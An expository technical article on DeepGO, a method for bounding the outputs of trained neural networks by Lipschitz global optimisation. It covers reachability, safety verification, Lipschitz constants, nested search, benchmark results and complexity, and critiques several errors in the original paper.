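# DeepGO: bounding the outputs of a neural network by Lipschitz global optimisation

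## The question DeepGO answers: which outputs can a set of inputs produce?

DeepGO is a method for finding the lowest and highest values an output of a trained neural network can take when the network's inputs vary within fixed limits. The software that implements the method is also called DeepGO. Wenjie Ruan and Marta Kwiatkowska of the University of Oxford and Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool presented the method in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* at IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in 2018. They also released a long version of the paper that year under the same title. The two versions differ in a few places, and one difference affects how to read the tool's results.

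### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns one of several labels to a list of numbers. For an image, these are the pixels' brightness values, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of the layer before, until there is one raw score per label, called a logit. A last layer, softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, called confidences, and the network's answer is the label with the highest confidence. A classifier with m labels is therefore a function f that maps an input x to the confidences c₁(x), …, c_m(x). These confidences may not match how often the network is right, so a network may be wrong in far more than 1% of the cases where it gives a label a confidence of 0.99.

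Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that a person hardly notices. They succeeded with every image they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. For one of their digit classifiers, an optimisation procedure found changes of about 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that made the network get every training image wrong. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, so testing with noise alone would have missed the problem.

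A better search would have exposed the weakness, but even a very good search can only prove that adversarial examples exist, not that there are none. If it finds nothing, there may be none to find, or the search may have missed them. For this reason, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, rule out attack methods as a way to certify a network and use "verification" only for techniques whose results come with a provable guarantee.

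A verifier should at least be sound. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a sound verifier as one that is always right when it reports that a property holds. It may still raise false alarms or fail to reach a verdict. The survey calls a verifier complete if it always reaches a verdict and is also right whenever it reports a violation.

### The reachability problem

DeepGO's guarantee applies to a box of inputs, in which some values vary, each within its own interval, and the rest stay fixed. In one set of tests, eight pixels of a 14 × 14 digit image could each take any value from 0 to 1 while the other 188 stayed the same. Even one varying value gives infinitely many possible inputs, so testing them all is impossible.

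The user also picks a function o that turns the network's list of confidences into one number. For example, o might return the confidence of the label "0". The function w(x) = o(f(x)) then maps each input to a number, and the reachability problem is to find the lowest and highest values of w over the box. Huang and colleagues distinguish this from the harder task of describing the full set of output vectors, which can have a complicated shape in m dimensions.

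A computer search stops after finitely many steps, so the answer comes with an error tolerance ε. In the proceedings, Ruan and colleagues define a solution as a pair of numbers, a lower bound l and an upper bound u, that satisfy

min w − ε ≤ l ≤ min w + ε

max w − ε ≤ u ≤ max w + ε

where the minimum and maximum run over the input box. The difference u − l is the reachability diameter. Since each end can be off by ε, the diameter can be off by 2ε.

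The network produces every value between the true minimum and the true maximum. A straight line connects an input where w is lowest to an input where it is highest. Every point on that line is an allowed input, because a box contains the whole line between any two of its points. Since w changes continuously along the line, it takes every value between its minimum and maximum. This argument covers only the true range. The reported l and u may lie outside that range by up to ε, and no input produces the extra values.

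They may also fall short of it, which matters more. The definition lets l lie above the true minimum. If a confidence can fall to 0.70 and ε is 0.05, then l = 0.75 is a correct answer to the problem as posed, but not a guaranteed lower bound. The guaranteed lower and upper bounds are l − ε and u + ε.

In the long version, Ruan and colleagues set an even looser condition, requiring only that l ≥ min w − ε and u ≤ max w + ε. This doesn't limit how far l may lie above the minimum, so a single value from the middle of the range could serve as both l and u. They seem to have intended the two-sided form, which Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) repeat for a successor tool, DeepAgn, in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*. DeepNNC, a verifier for networks that steer a physical system, instead reports only bounds that err on the safe side (*Reachability Analysis of Neural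 Network Control Systems*, 2023). Its lower bound never exceeds the true minimum, so the reported range always covers the true one.

### Output range, safety and robustness

Ruan and colleagues show that three questions about networks become this one problem, depending on the choice of o.

If o returns the network's confidence in one label, the result is the range of that confidence, called the label's output range. In one example, a network gave an image of a "0" the correct label with 99.95% confidence. With eight chosen pixels free to vary and ε = 0.05, DeepGO returned a range of 74.36% to 99.98%. The same analysis works on logits. The logit for "0" was 11.806 for the original image and ranged from 7.007 to 13.403.

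The safety question is whether the label ever changes. A network is safe for an input x and a box around it if every input in the box gets the same label as x. (The label need not be correct. A network that misreads a digit in the same way throughout the box counts as safe.) To turn this into a reachability problem, let j be the original label and consider the margin

g(x′) = the largest value of cᵢ(x′) − cⱼ(x′) over all labels i.

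Both versions of the paper state the theorem that the network is safe if and only if the reported upper bound u of this margin is at most 0. The theorem fails as stated because "all labels" includes j itself, and cⱼ − cⱼ is 0, so g can never fall below zero. On a safe box g is zero everywhere, and the test result then depends on whether the numerical error is positive or negative. With ε = 0.05, a safe box may get u = 0.03 and fail. An unsafe box, on which some rival label exceeds j by 0.04, may get u = −0.01 and pass, which makes the test unsound.

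The repair is small. Leave j out, so that the margin compares the original label only with its rivals. This margin is negative wherever the original label wins, and the more clearly it wins the more negative the margin is, which makes room for the error. The true maximum is at most u + ε, so:

- if u + ε < 0, no rival ever catches up and the network is safe on the box;
- if u − ε > 0, some input in the box gets a different label, so the network is unsafe;
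- if u lies between −ε and ε, the result does not decide the question, and the search has to run again with a smaller ε.

The undecided band is 2ε wide, matching the 2ε error that Ruan and colleagues give for the safety decision. For any fixed ε above zero, the approach leaves some cases undecided, so its listing among the complete methods in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) needs qualification.

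Often a simpler test is enough, with no need for a margin function. Confidences sum to 1, so a label with confidence above ½ must rank first. If l is the reported lower bound on the original label's confidence, then l − ε > ½ proves safety. In the example above, Ruan and colleagues argue that the other labels can share at most 1 − 0.7436, which is less than 0.7436. They do not subtract the tolerance, but doing so only lowers the bound to 69.36%, which is still above one half. A set of inputs can fail this test and still be safe, because one label among ten can rank first with a confidence of 0.3.

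Ruan and colleagues use the diameter to compare two networks on the same task. Given the same box, the same o and the same ε, they call the network with the smaller diameter more robust. They also compare the diameters of two boxes for one network, which shows which groups of pixels it is most sensitive to. On one image of a "9", one network's confidence ranged from 94.2% to 100% and another's from 1.8% to 100%. When ε is 0.05, each diameter may be off by 0.10, so error could account for at most 0.20 of the 0.924 difference between them.

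A small diameter does not guarantee safety, however. A confidence that ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 has a diameter of only 0.1 but may well cross the point where the label changes, while one that ranges from 0.6 to 1 has a diameter four times as large and never crosses it. A network that ignored its input would have a diameter of zero, so it would count as perfectly robust by this measure.

### How fast an output can change

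To bound w on inputs that nobody has tried, DeepGO needs some limit on how quickly w can change. That limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that

|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y in the box, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them (below, the ordinary straight-line distance). Suppose K is 2 and a label has confidence 0.9 at some input. Then at any input less than 0.2 away its confidence is still above one half, and the label cannot have changed. One evaluation of the network has settled the matter for a whole neighbourhood. Any number larger than a valid K is valid too, but says less. Ruan and colleagues call the smallest valid one the best Lipschitz constant.

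For a smooth function, the best Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the box. This makes it possible to work through a network layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed number to each result, and applies an activation function to each sum. Adding fixed numbers does not change the distances between points. The matrix stretches those distances by at most its norm ‖W‖, its largest singular value, and the activation function stretches them by at most its steepest slope.

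The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Its slope is 0 or 1, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most ‖W‖, as Szegedy and colleagues showed. They also showed that max-pooling layers, which keep the largest number in each group, never increase the distance between two inputs. Ruan and colleagues added three more cases.

Sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is s(1 − s) where its output is s. The slope peaks at ¼ when s is ½, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is ¼‖W‖. The proceedings paper has ½‖W‖ in the theorem and ¼‖W‖ in the proof, and the long version has ½‖W‖ in both. Both are valid upper bounds, but ¼‖W‖ is the sharp one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) confirms it with a proof and a numerical check. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has slope 1 − t² where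 its output is t. This slope is at most 1, so the layer's constant is ‖W‖.

With softmax the paper contains an actual error. Call the logits x₁, …, x_m and the resulting confidences s₁, …, s_m. The correct derivatives, as Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, sets them out, are

∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ = sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), and ∂sᵢ/∂xⱼ = −sᵢsⱼ when i and j differ.

Ruan and colleagues write the same expressions with the logits x where the confidences s belong, so their constant is the largest value of |xᵢ| + |xᵢxⱼ|, which depends on the size of the logits. This can be much too big. In the example of the "0", one logit is 13.4, so the formula gives at least 13.4. Worse, it can also be too small. With two labels and both logits between −0.1 and 0.1, it gives 0.11, while the true constant is ½. With the confidences restored, the expression never exceeds 2 and is a valid but loose bound. Nair proves that ½ is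 the exact constant for softmax under all the usual ways of measuring distance. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's main point, because softmax does have a finite constant.

Ruan and colleagues state that all known layers used in classification are Lipschitz continuous, meaning each has some finite K. Attention, the core layer of large language models, is a partial exception. According to Luo and colleagues, it has a finite constant on any bounded region, but no single constant holds for inputs of every size. An input box is bounded, so the reachability problem still makes sense for networks with attention.

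When one layer feeds another, their constants multiply. If the first layer at most doubles a distance and the second at most triples it, the two together stretch it at most six times. The deepest network in DeepGO's tests has 19 layers. If each layer of a network that deep had a constant of 2, the product would be 2¹⁹, or 524,288. With that K, changing one pixel's brightness by one step out of 255 could change a confidence by up to about 2,056. A confidence can never change by more than 1, so this limit is true but adds no information.

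Real networks can have products of this size. Szegedy and colleagues computed limits ranging from 2.75 to 11 for the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. Their product is about 793,000. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes more generally that the constant can grow exponentially with depth.

The product can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same change by its maximum, which need not happen. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an example with two neurons. The first computes ReLU(1000x) and the second applies ReLU to −1000 times the result. The product is a million, but the true constant is 0, because the first output is never negative and the second neuron therefore always outputs zero. In earlier measurements that they collect,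 the product overshoots by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. For a small three-layer digit classifier, however, they obtained a product of 26.78, against 17.88 from a much slower and more refined method.

Szegedy and colleagues had already concluded that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large bound does not show that any exist. Computing the best constant exactly is NP-hard, as *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. DeepGO's search converges faster the closer K is to the best constant, so in practice Ruan and colleagues estimate K from the outputs that the search has already computed.

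## How DeepGO computes its bounds, and when they are guaranteed

DeepGO uses the same search method to find both ends of the range, since the highest value of w is minus the lowest value of −w. Ruan and colleagues based the basic search on an algorithm that S. A. Piyavskii published in 1972. It handles a single varying input, and DeepGO nests copies of it to handle more.

### One varying input

Suppose one input x varies between a and b, and K is a valid Lipschitz constant for w. Evaluating the network at a point y gives w(y), and at a distance d from y, w cannot be lower than w(y) − Kd. On a graph, this limit is a pair of straight lines that fall away from the evaluated point, with slope K on the left and −K on the right. The lines from two neighbouring evaluated points meet between those points, so evaluating several points gives a sawtooth that w never goes below. The lowest tip of the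 sawtooth is a lower bound on w over the whole interval.

For neighbouring points p < q, the two lines meet at

x = (p + q)/2 − (w(q) − w(p))/(2K)

and their height there is

z = (w(p) + w(q))/2 − K(q − p)/2.

The search first evaluates the network at both ends of the interval. At each step it takes the tooth with the lowest z, evaluates the network at that tooth's x, and replaces the tooth with two shallower ones. The lower bound l is the lowest z among the current teeth. The upper bound u is the lowest value of w found so far. The true minimum lies between l and u, and the search stops when u − l ≤ ε.

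Take w(x) = |x − 0.3| on the interval from 0 to 1, with K = 2. The true minimum is 0, at x = 0.3. The ends give 0.3 and 0.7, and the lines from them meet at x = 0.4, at a height of −0.5. Evaluating there gives 0.1 and leaves two teeth, both at −0.2, with their tips at 0.25 and 0.55. The search continues like this:

| New points evaluated | Lower bound l | Upper bound u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
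| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 and 0.55 | −0.075 | 0.05 |
| 0.1875 and 0.3125 | −0.03125 | 0.0125 |

With ε = 0.05, the search stops here, after seven evaluations. Only one of them was between 0.4 and 1. The sawtooth lower bound never drops below 0.025 on that side, which is above the 0.0125 already found, so the minimum cannot be there.

The choice of K strongly affects how many steps the search needs. The steepest slope of this function is 1. With K = 1, the third evaluation is at exactly 0.3 and closes the gap between the bounds. With K = 10, the first lower bound is −4.5, and the search needs many more steps to raise it.

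In the long version, Ruan and colleagues show that the search makes steady progress. Each new tooth ends halfway between the old tooth and the new value (for example, −0.2 is halfway between −0.5 and 0.1). While the gap is wider than ε, the new value is more than ε above the old tooth, so the new teeth are more than ε/2 higher than the old one. The same formulas imply that every new point lies more than ε/K from its neighbours, so the search needs at most about K(b − a)/ε evaluations.

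This spacing also fixes two flaws in the paper's convergence proof. Ruan and colleagues show that the lower bound keeps rising and never passes the minimum, and conclude that it reaches the minimum, but a rising sequence can level off below it. For the upper bound, they assume that the evaluated points eventually fill the whole interval, although the search saves time by skipping parts of it. Since the search must bring the upper and lower bounds within any ε > 0 of each other in finitely many steps, the bounds converge without either assumption.

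When the search stops, l and u are both within ε of the true minimum. DeepNNC, the verifier for control systems, reports l. DeepGO reports the value of w at a particular input, which may be above the true minimum, but the user also gets the image that produces it. The paper's formula uses the input at the tip of the lowest tooth. The search has not evaluated w there, and w may be far above u, so the safe choice is the input that gave u.

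### Several varying inputs

With two varying inputs, x₁ and x₂, DeepGO rewrites the problem as

min over x₁ of φ(x₁), where φ(x₁) = min over x₂ of w(x₁, x₂).

The outer search minimises φ, a function of x₁ alone. To compute a value such as φ(0.4), it fixes x₁ at 0.4 and runs a complete inner search over x₂. Each further input adds another level of search, and each evaluation in the innermost search is one run of the network.

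Nesting is one of two established ways to reduce a search over many variables to a search over one. The other runs a single space-filling curve through the box. *Convergence conditions and numerical comparison of global optimization methods* (Grishagin, Israfilov and Sergeyev, 2018) compares the two.

The outer search needs a Lipschitz constant for φ, and the constant K for w is also valid for φ. Suppose x₂ = t gives the lowest value of w when x₁ = 0.4. If x₁ moves to 0.5, t is still an allowed value of x₂, because in a box the interval for one input does not depend on the others. The value of w at (0.5, t) is at most 0.1K higher than at (0.4, t), so φ(0.5) is at most φ(0.4) + 0.1K. The same argument works in the other direction and for any two values of x₁, so φ changes by at most K times the change in x₁.

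Errors build up across the nested searches. An inner search stops within its own tolerance, so the outer search works with slightly wrong values of φ. If these are off by up to ε₂, each outer tooth and the best value found can also be too high or too low by up to ε₂. Ruan and colleagues prove that the final error is then at most ε₁ + ε₂, where ε₁ is the tolerance of the outer search. Each further input adds another tolerance, so with n varying inputs and the same ε at every level, the error can reach nε.

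The paper doesn't make clear whether the ε = 0.05 in the digit tests is the tolerance for the final answer or for each one-dimensional search. The definition of the reachability problem applies ε to the final answer, while the stopping rule applies it to each search. The tests varied eight pixels, so if 0.05 was the tolerance at each level, each end of a reported range could be off by 0.40. For the image of a "0" with a reported minimum confidence of 74.36%, the guaranteed minimum would then be 34.36%, not 69.36%. A confidence of 34.36% is too low to prove by itself that the label never changes. For the network with a reported minimum of 94.2% on a "9", the guaranteed minimum would be 54.2%, which is still high enough. To keep the total error to 0.05, each level would need a tolerance of 0.00625.

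The actual error is probably well below nε, because the best value found is often much closer to the minimum than the tolerance requires. In the worked example, the best value was off by 0.0125 when ε was 0.05. But errors from different levels don't cancel if each search passes its best value to the level above, since that value is never below the true minimum.

### The adaptive variant

Plain nesting wastes computation because it finishes every inner search, even where the first few values suggest that the minimum is elsewhere, and shares no information between inner searches. The user also has to fix the inner tolerances in advance and start again if they turn out to be too coarse.

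*Adaptive nested optimization scheme for multidimensional global search* (Gergel, Grishagin and Gergel, 2015) keeps all the one-dimensional searches open at once. Its algorithm scores each search by its most promising interval and makes the next evaluation in the search with the highest score. While an inner search is unfinished, the algorithm uses its best value so far as a provisional value in the search above it. If the inner search later finds a lower value, the algorithm passes the correction up through all the levels above.

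On one test function of two variables, the adaptive scheme needed 257 evaluations and plain nesting needed 1,139. The advantage was smaller over 100 random functions of the same type. After 150 evaluations, the adaptive scheme had solved 72 of them and plain nesting had solved 73, but the adaptive scheme had solved all 100 by 700 evaluations, while plain nesting took 1,100. On a harder set of functions with five variables, plain nesting did much worse.

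Ruan and colleagues describe a version of this scheme and state that it does not compromise convergence, but their error proof does not cover it. The proof assumes that every inner search has finished to within its tolerance. A provisional value may be much too high, in which case the teeth built on it are also too high and may exclude the region that contains the minimum. Gergel and colleagues prove that their own scheme converges over an infinite run, but their theorem does not bound the error after a finite one. It also requires a slope estimate above twice the true Lipschitz constant and sets limits on the errors around the minimum.

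Provided K is valid, the lower bound stays valid if each inner search returns its own lower bound l separately from its best value, and the outer search builds its teeth from l. The inner minimum is never below l, even if the inner search hasn't finished.

### Estimating K during the search

When only one input varies, a proven K keeps the sawtooth below w at every step, so a user can stop early and still have a true lower bound. However, it is hard to find a proven K small enough to use. The product in the 19-layer example gives K = 524,288. With that K, ε = 0.05 and a single input varying from 0 to 1, the search would need more than five million evaluations even if the output were constant.

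Ruan and colleagues therefore also let DeepGO estimate K from the values it has already computed:

K = η · max |w(yⱼ) − w(yⱼ₋₁)| / |yⱼ − yⱼ₋₁|

where the maximum runs over neighbouring evaluated points and η is some factor above 1. They argue that as the number of evaluations goes to infinity, the steepest slope between neighbours approaches the steepest slope of the function. Multiplying by η then gives a number above the best Lipschitz constant, so the search still converges.

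This argument doesn't cover an actual run, which stops after finitely many evaluations, when K may still be too small. The slope between two sampled points never exceeds the function's steepest slope, so only the factor η can raise the estimate above the best constant, and only if the sampled slopes are already close to it. More evaluations may not help, because the limit requires points close together around the steepest part of the function, and a search with too small a K may already have excluded that part.

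A constructed example, not taken from the paper, shows how this can fail. Let w be 0.9 everywhere on [0, 1] except for a V-shaped dip between 0.60 and 0.64, where it falls to 0.2. Both ends give 0.9, so the estimated slope is 0, K is 0, and the sawtooth is a flat line at 0.9. The bounds are then equal, and the search stops after two evaluations with a minimum of 0.9. If w is the confidence in the original label, this result appears to prove safety, but some other label may well rank first at the bottom of the dip. The sides of the dip have a slope of 35. With K = 35, the same search evaluates 0.625, which is inside the dip, within its first nine evaluations.

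A minimum value for K would prevent the immediate stop. The paper's formula has none, whereas Gergel and colleagues set their estimate to 1 whenever all the sampled slopes are 0. With that rule added, DeepGO's search finds this dip. But if the dip were between 0.57 and 0.61 instead, the search with ε = 0.05 would evaluate 17 evenly spaced points, miss the dip and stop. A minimum for K makes such failures rarer, but rules them out only if the minimum is itself a valid Lipschitz constant.

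Confidences are prone to this problem because softmax flattens them near 0 and 1. The slope of a confidence s with respect to its own logit is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a confidence of 50% but only about 0.0005 at 99.95%. A search that starts where the network is very confident may therefore measure only tiny slopes, even if the confidence drops steeply near a change of label. Searching over the logits avoids the flattening, but a logit can also have narrow dips.

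Ruan and colleagues say on the project's code page that they set K before the search in their tests on two-input networks, and estimated it during the search in their tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The bounds in the two-input tests are guaranteed if the chosen K was valid. The MNIST ranges are not guaranteed, despite the mention of guarantees in the paper's title.

Some of the MNIST results do not depend on the estimate of K. Each value the search computes is a real output of the network, so an image that the network misclassifies is an adversarial example whatever K was, and an "unsafe" verdict that comes with such an image is correct. A "safe" verdict relies on the claim that no lower value exists. The search may miss a lower value if K is underestimated, so "safe" verdicts are only as reliable as the estimate.

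DeepAgn, the successor tool, uses the same rule for estimating K. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed values of K when using the tool to find the maximum safe radius, which is the largest distance from an input within which no adversarial example exists. The answer was wrong with K = 0.1 and exact with K at 1 or more, though larger values took more iterations. This confirms that too small a K produces false results in practice, but the test didn't measure how often the estimation rule sets K too low.

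The same issue is more serious for DeepNNC, because *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* contains a theorem that the tool is sound at every iteration. The proof requires a valid Lipschitz constant for each interval between evaluated points, but the tool only estimates these constants. Its estimates depend mostly on the slopes of the neighbouring intervals when an interval is short, and on the steepest slope found anywhere when it is long. On the function with the dip, all these slopes start at 0, so the theorem's premise fails. In the experiments, a grid search with 1,000 points found no state outside the ranges DeepNNC had computed. This is good evidence that the ranges are correct for the systems tested, but it does not prove it.

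A run with an estimated K can still support a conditional guarantee. In the example with the dip, the two end values of 0.9 prove that the confidence stays above one half if the true constant is below 0.8, because the lowest value of the tooth is 0.9 − K/2. Anyone with the evaluated points can calculate this threshold after a one-dimensional run and judge whether the network could be steeper than that. Here the true constant is 35, so the two evaluations prove very little.

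### Getting a K that is both proven and small

A full guarantee needs a proven upper limit on the slope, and the search is practical only if that limit is fairly tight. On the small digit classifier that Kuang and colleagues measured, replacing the product, 26.78, with the refined constant, 17.88, would reduce DeepGO's work by about a third. For example, if ε is 0.05 and the output is nearly flat as one input varies from 0 to 1, the search has to divide that interval into at least 179 parts instead of 268. The saving would be far greater in deep networks, but a tight constant is also much harder to compute for them.

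DeepGO only needs a limit on the slope (a Lipschitz constant) inside the box, not over all inputs, and each level of the nested search only needs one for the input that varies at that level. If a pixel has little influence on the output, its constant may be far smaller than the whole network's.

One can also choose the Lipschitz bound before training. *Image Classification with LBDN*, a tutorial with code, shows how to train an MNIST classifier with such a bound built into the model. K is then known from the start, so DeepGO would not have to estimate it. This does not help with a network already trained without a bound, which is the case DeepGO was designed for.

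## What the tests showed, and how the cost grows

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with two verifiers from 2017 that turn a ReLU network into constraints for a solver. Reluplex, by Guy Katz and colleagues, decides whether any allowed input produces an output with a given property. SHERLOCK computes an output range by alternating between a local search that follows the slope and a global search that uses integer programming.

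### Speed on networks with two inputs

For the speed test, Ruan and colleagues trained six networks, each with two inputs and one output, and let both inputs vary from 0 to 10.

| Layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
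| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO averaged about 5 seconds and SHERLOCK about 183, so DeepGO was 36 times as fast. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the last two networks, which account for 97% of SHERLOCK's total time. On the first four, DeepGO was only about 2.2 times as fast.

Reluplex finished only two of the six. On those two, DeepGO was about 680 times as fast, but the task doesn't suit Reluplex. Each Reluplex run gives a yes-or-no answer, so finding a range takes a series of runs to close in on each end.

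The comparison was uncontrolled. Ruan and colleagues copied the rival tools' times from the SHERLOCK paper, whose experiments ran on a 23-core workstation, and ran DeepGO on a laptop, so the hardware favoured the rivals. They also trained their own networks on the same data, and two networks of the same size can differ a lot in how steep they are and how hard they are to verify. The choice of two inputs matters even more, because only a single input would suit DeepGO better.

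Ruan and colleagues conclude that more neurons and layers do not slow DeepGO down much. DeepGO took less time on the network with 1,000 neurons than on either network with 500, which supports this. But it took longest on the six-layer network, and with only one deep network in the test, it is hard to tell whether depth was the reason.

The tests also included ACAS Xu, a set of small networks, each with five inputs, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. DeepGO was about as fast as a method called BaB (for "branch and bound") and faster than the other tools with published times.

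### Eight pixels of a digit

The tests on MNIST digits used deeper networks and varied more inputs. Ruan and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks, with 5 to 19 layers and accuracies of 95% to 99%, on images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. They chose 20 images, two of each digit, and picked four groups of eight pixels by hand, which made 560 combinations of network, image and group. In each, the eight pixels could take any brightness from 0 to 1, and ε was 0.05. Eight pixels are 4% of the image, and a "safe" result does not cover changes to any of the other 188.

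On the image of the "0", the shallowest network had a range of 74.36% to 99.98%, and Ruan and colleagues declared it safe on that box. On the image of the "9", where they used a different group of pixels, they also declared the network with a range of 94.2% to 100% safe. The 19-layer network had a range of 1.8% to 100%, and at the lower end it read the "9" as an "8". That misreading is certain, but the two "safe" verdicts depend on an estimated K.

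No network was safe in every case. The three worst included the shallowest, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that well-chosen layers make a network safer than very few or very many layers do. Seven networks are too few to show this, especially since they also differ in their types of layer. The results for the pixel groups are more convincing. The same two groups tended to be the most vulnerable across the networks, which suggests that some parts of a digit matter more than others, whatever the architecture.

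### Why each extra input multiplies the work

With one varying input, the search needs at most about K(b − a)/ε evaluations of the network. The number of neurons does not appear in this formula, but a larger network makes each evaluation slower, and K tends to grow with depth.

The number of varying inputs, n, has a much stronger effect. In the plain nested scheme, every evaluation at one level starts a complete search at the next. If each search takes 20 evaluations, the total is 20ⁿ:

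| Varying inputs | Network evaluations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 4 | 160,000 |
| 8 | 25.6 billion |

For all 196 pixels of the small digit images, the total would have 256 digits.

The MNIST tests cannot have used plain nesting with 20 evaluations per level. Each of the 560 cases needs one search for the minimum and one for the maximum, so the full set would have taken 332 days at a million evaluations per second. Ruan and colleagues give no running times or evaluation counts for these tests, but the real counts must have been far lower. With three evaluations per level, for example, a search over eight pixels needs 6,561 evaluations.

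Such low counts have two likely explanations. The adaptive variant may have skipped most of the inner searches, which would be a real reduction in computation. Or the estimated K may have been small, which also ends searches early but makes them more likely to miss a narrow dip in confidence.

Greater accuracy also requires more computation with every added input. With eight inputs, keeping the total error to 0.05 requires a tolerance of one eighth of that at each level. This raises the limit on evaluations eightfold at each level, and by a factor of 8⁸, or almost 17 million, for the whole search.

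Ruan and colleagues write that DeepGO can handle state-of-the-art networks with millions of neurons. In principle it can, because the search needs only the network's outputs and some value for K. But their tests went no further than classifiers for 14 × 14 images, and they left better scaling to models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for future work. Huang and colleagues, including Ruan, later wrote in a survey that the algorithm "is restricted by the number of dimensions to be perturbed".

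### Is the exponential cost avoidable?

Ruan and colleagues argue in the long version of their paper that the reachability problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. If reachability is NP-complete, any verifier will probably be slow on some networks. The conclusion holds for ReLU networks, but both halves of the proof need fixing.

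The first half is meant to show that the problem is in NP. Ruan and colleagues guess which inputs have to change and in what order, and then apply the one-dimensional search to one input after another. This does not generally find the joint optimum. Take

w(x, y) = 2|x − y| − x

with both inputs between 0 and 1, starting from (0, 0), where w is 0. Changing x alone raises w, and so does changing y alone, so the procedure stays at (0, 0) in either order. Yet w(1, 1) is −1. A small ReLU network can compute this function, so the failure is possible in practice. If the argument instead means a full nested search, it finds the right answer but takes exponentially many evaluations. This counterexample does not come from a published critique, but it is easy to check by hand.

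Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, give a proof that works for ReLU networks. They guess which ReLU neurons receive a positive input, rather than guessing the network's inputs. With that choice fixed, the network's computation is linear, so linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists and find one if it does. A longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the proof to all piecewise linear activation functions. The extended proof does not cover sigmoid or softmax, which DeepGO accepts.

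The second half is meant to show that reachability is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses. Ruan and colleagues build a network with one input per variable, where a positive input stands for true and a negative one for false. The first layer splits each input v into ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). The second layer adds the three relevant parts for each clause, so the sum is positive if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. The function w is minus the smallest of these sums.

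The DeepGO paper claims that the formula is satisfiable if and only if w cannot reach 0. But w is 0 whenever any clause fails, and a satisfiable formula usually has failing assignments as well. For example, a formula that only requires v to be true is satisfiable, yet w is 0 when v is false (v = −1).

The correct statement is that the formula is satisfiable exactly when the minimum of w is below 0. This correction is not in the published literature either, but it follows from the construction. When the inputs range from −1 to 1, the minimum is at most −1 if the formula is satisfiable and exactly 0 otherwise. Approximating the minimum with an error below ½ is therefore enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable, so even the approximate problem that DeepGO solves is NP-hard.

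Sälzer and Lange criticise this reduction for a different reason. They object to treating every negative number as "false", because adding the same number to two negative numbers can give results with different signs. For example, adding 2 to −3 gives −1, but adding 2 to −1 gives 1. The objection does not seem to apply to the construction described here, where ReLU sets all negative numbers to zero before the network adds anything. Sälzer and Lange do not repair this reduction, but they fix a similar one by Katz and colleagues. They do not doubt that the problem is NP-complete, and they show that it stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and one output.

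Ruan and colleagues consider it an advantage that DeepGO's complexity depends on the number of varying inputs rather than the much larger number of hidden neurons. NP-completeness alone doesn't show how much each number affects the running time. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied this for ReLU networks of fixed depth in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that implies 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Under this assumption, exact verification of a network with h hidden neurons and n inputs takes time that grows as h to a power proportional to n.

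The computation therefore grows exponentially with the number of inputs for every exact verifier, not just DeepGO, on the hardest ReLU networks. But the networks people train may be much easier, and a verifier that exploits their structure can avoid much of this computation.

### Later tools that search over a few numbers

DeepAgn, the 2023 successor to DeepGO, extends the same search to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Zhang and colleagues compared it with POPQORN, a verifier for such networks, on MNIST images cut into sequences of frames. As the number of frames rose from 4 to 56, DeepAgn's average time rose from 254 to 314 seconds for a simple recurrent network, and from 251 to 492 seconds for an LSTM, a more complex type. These modest increases support the claim that network size has little effect on this kind of search.

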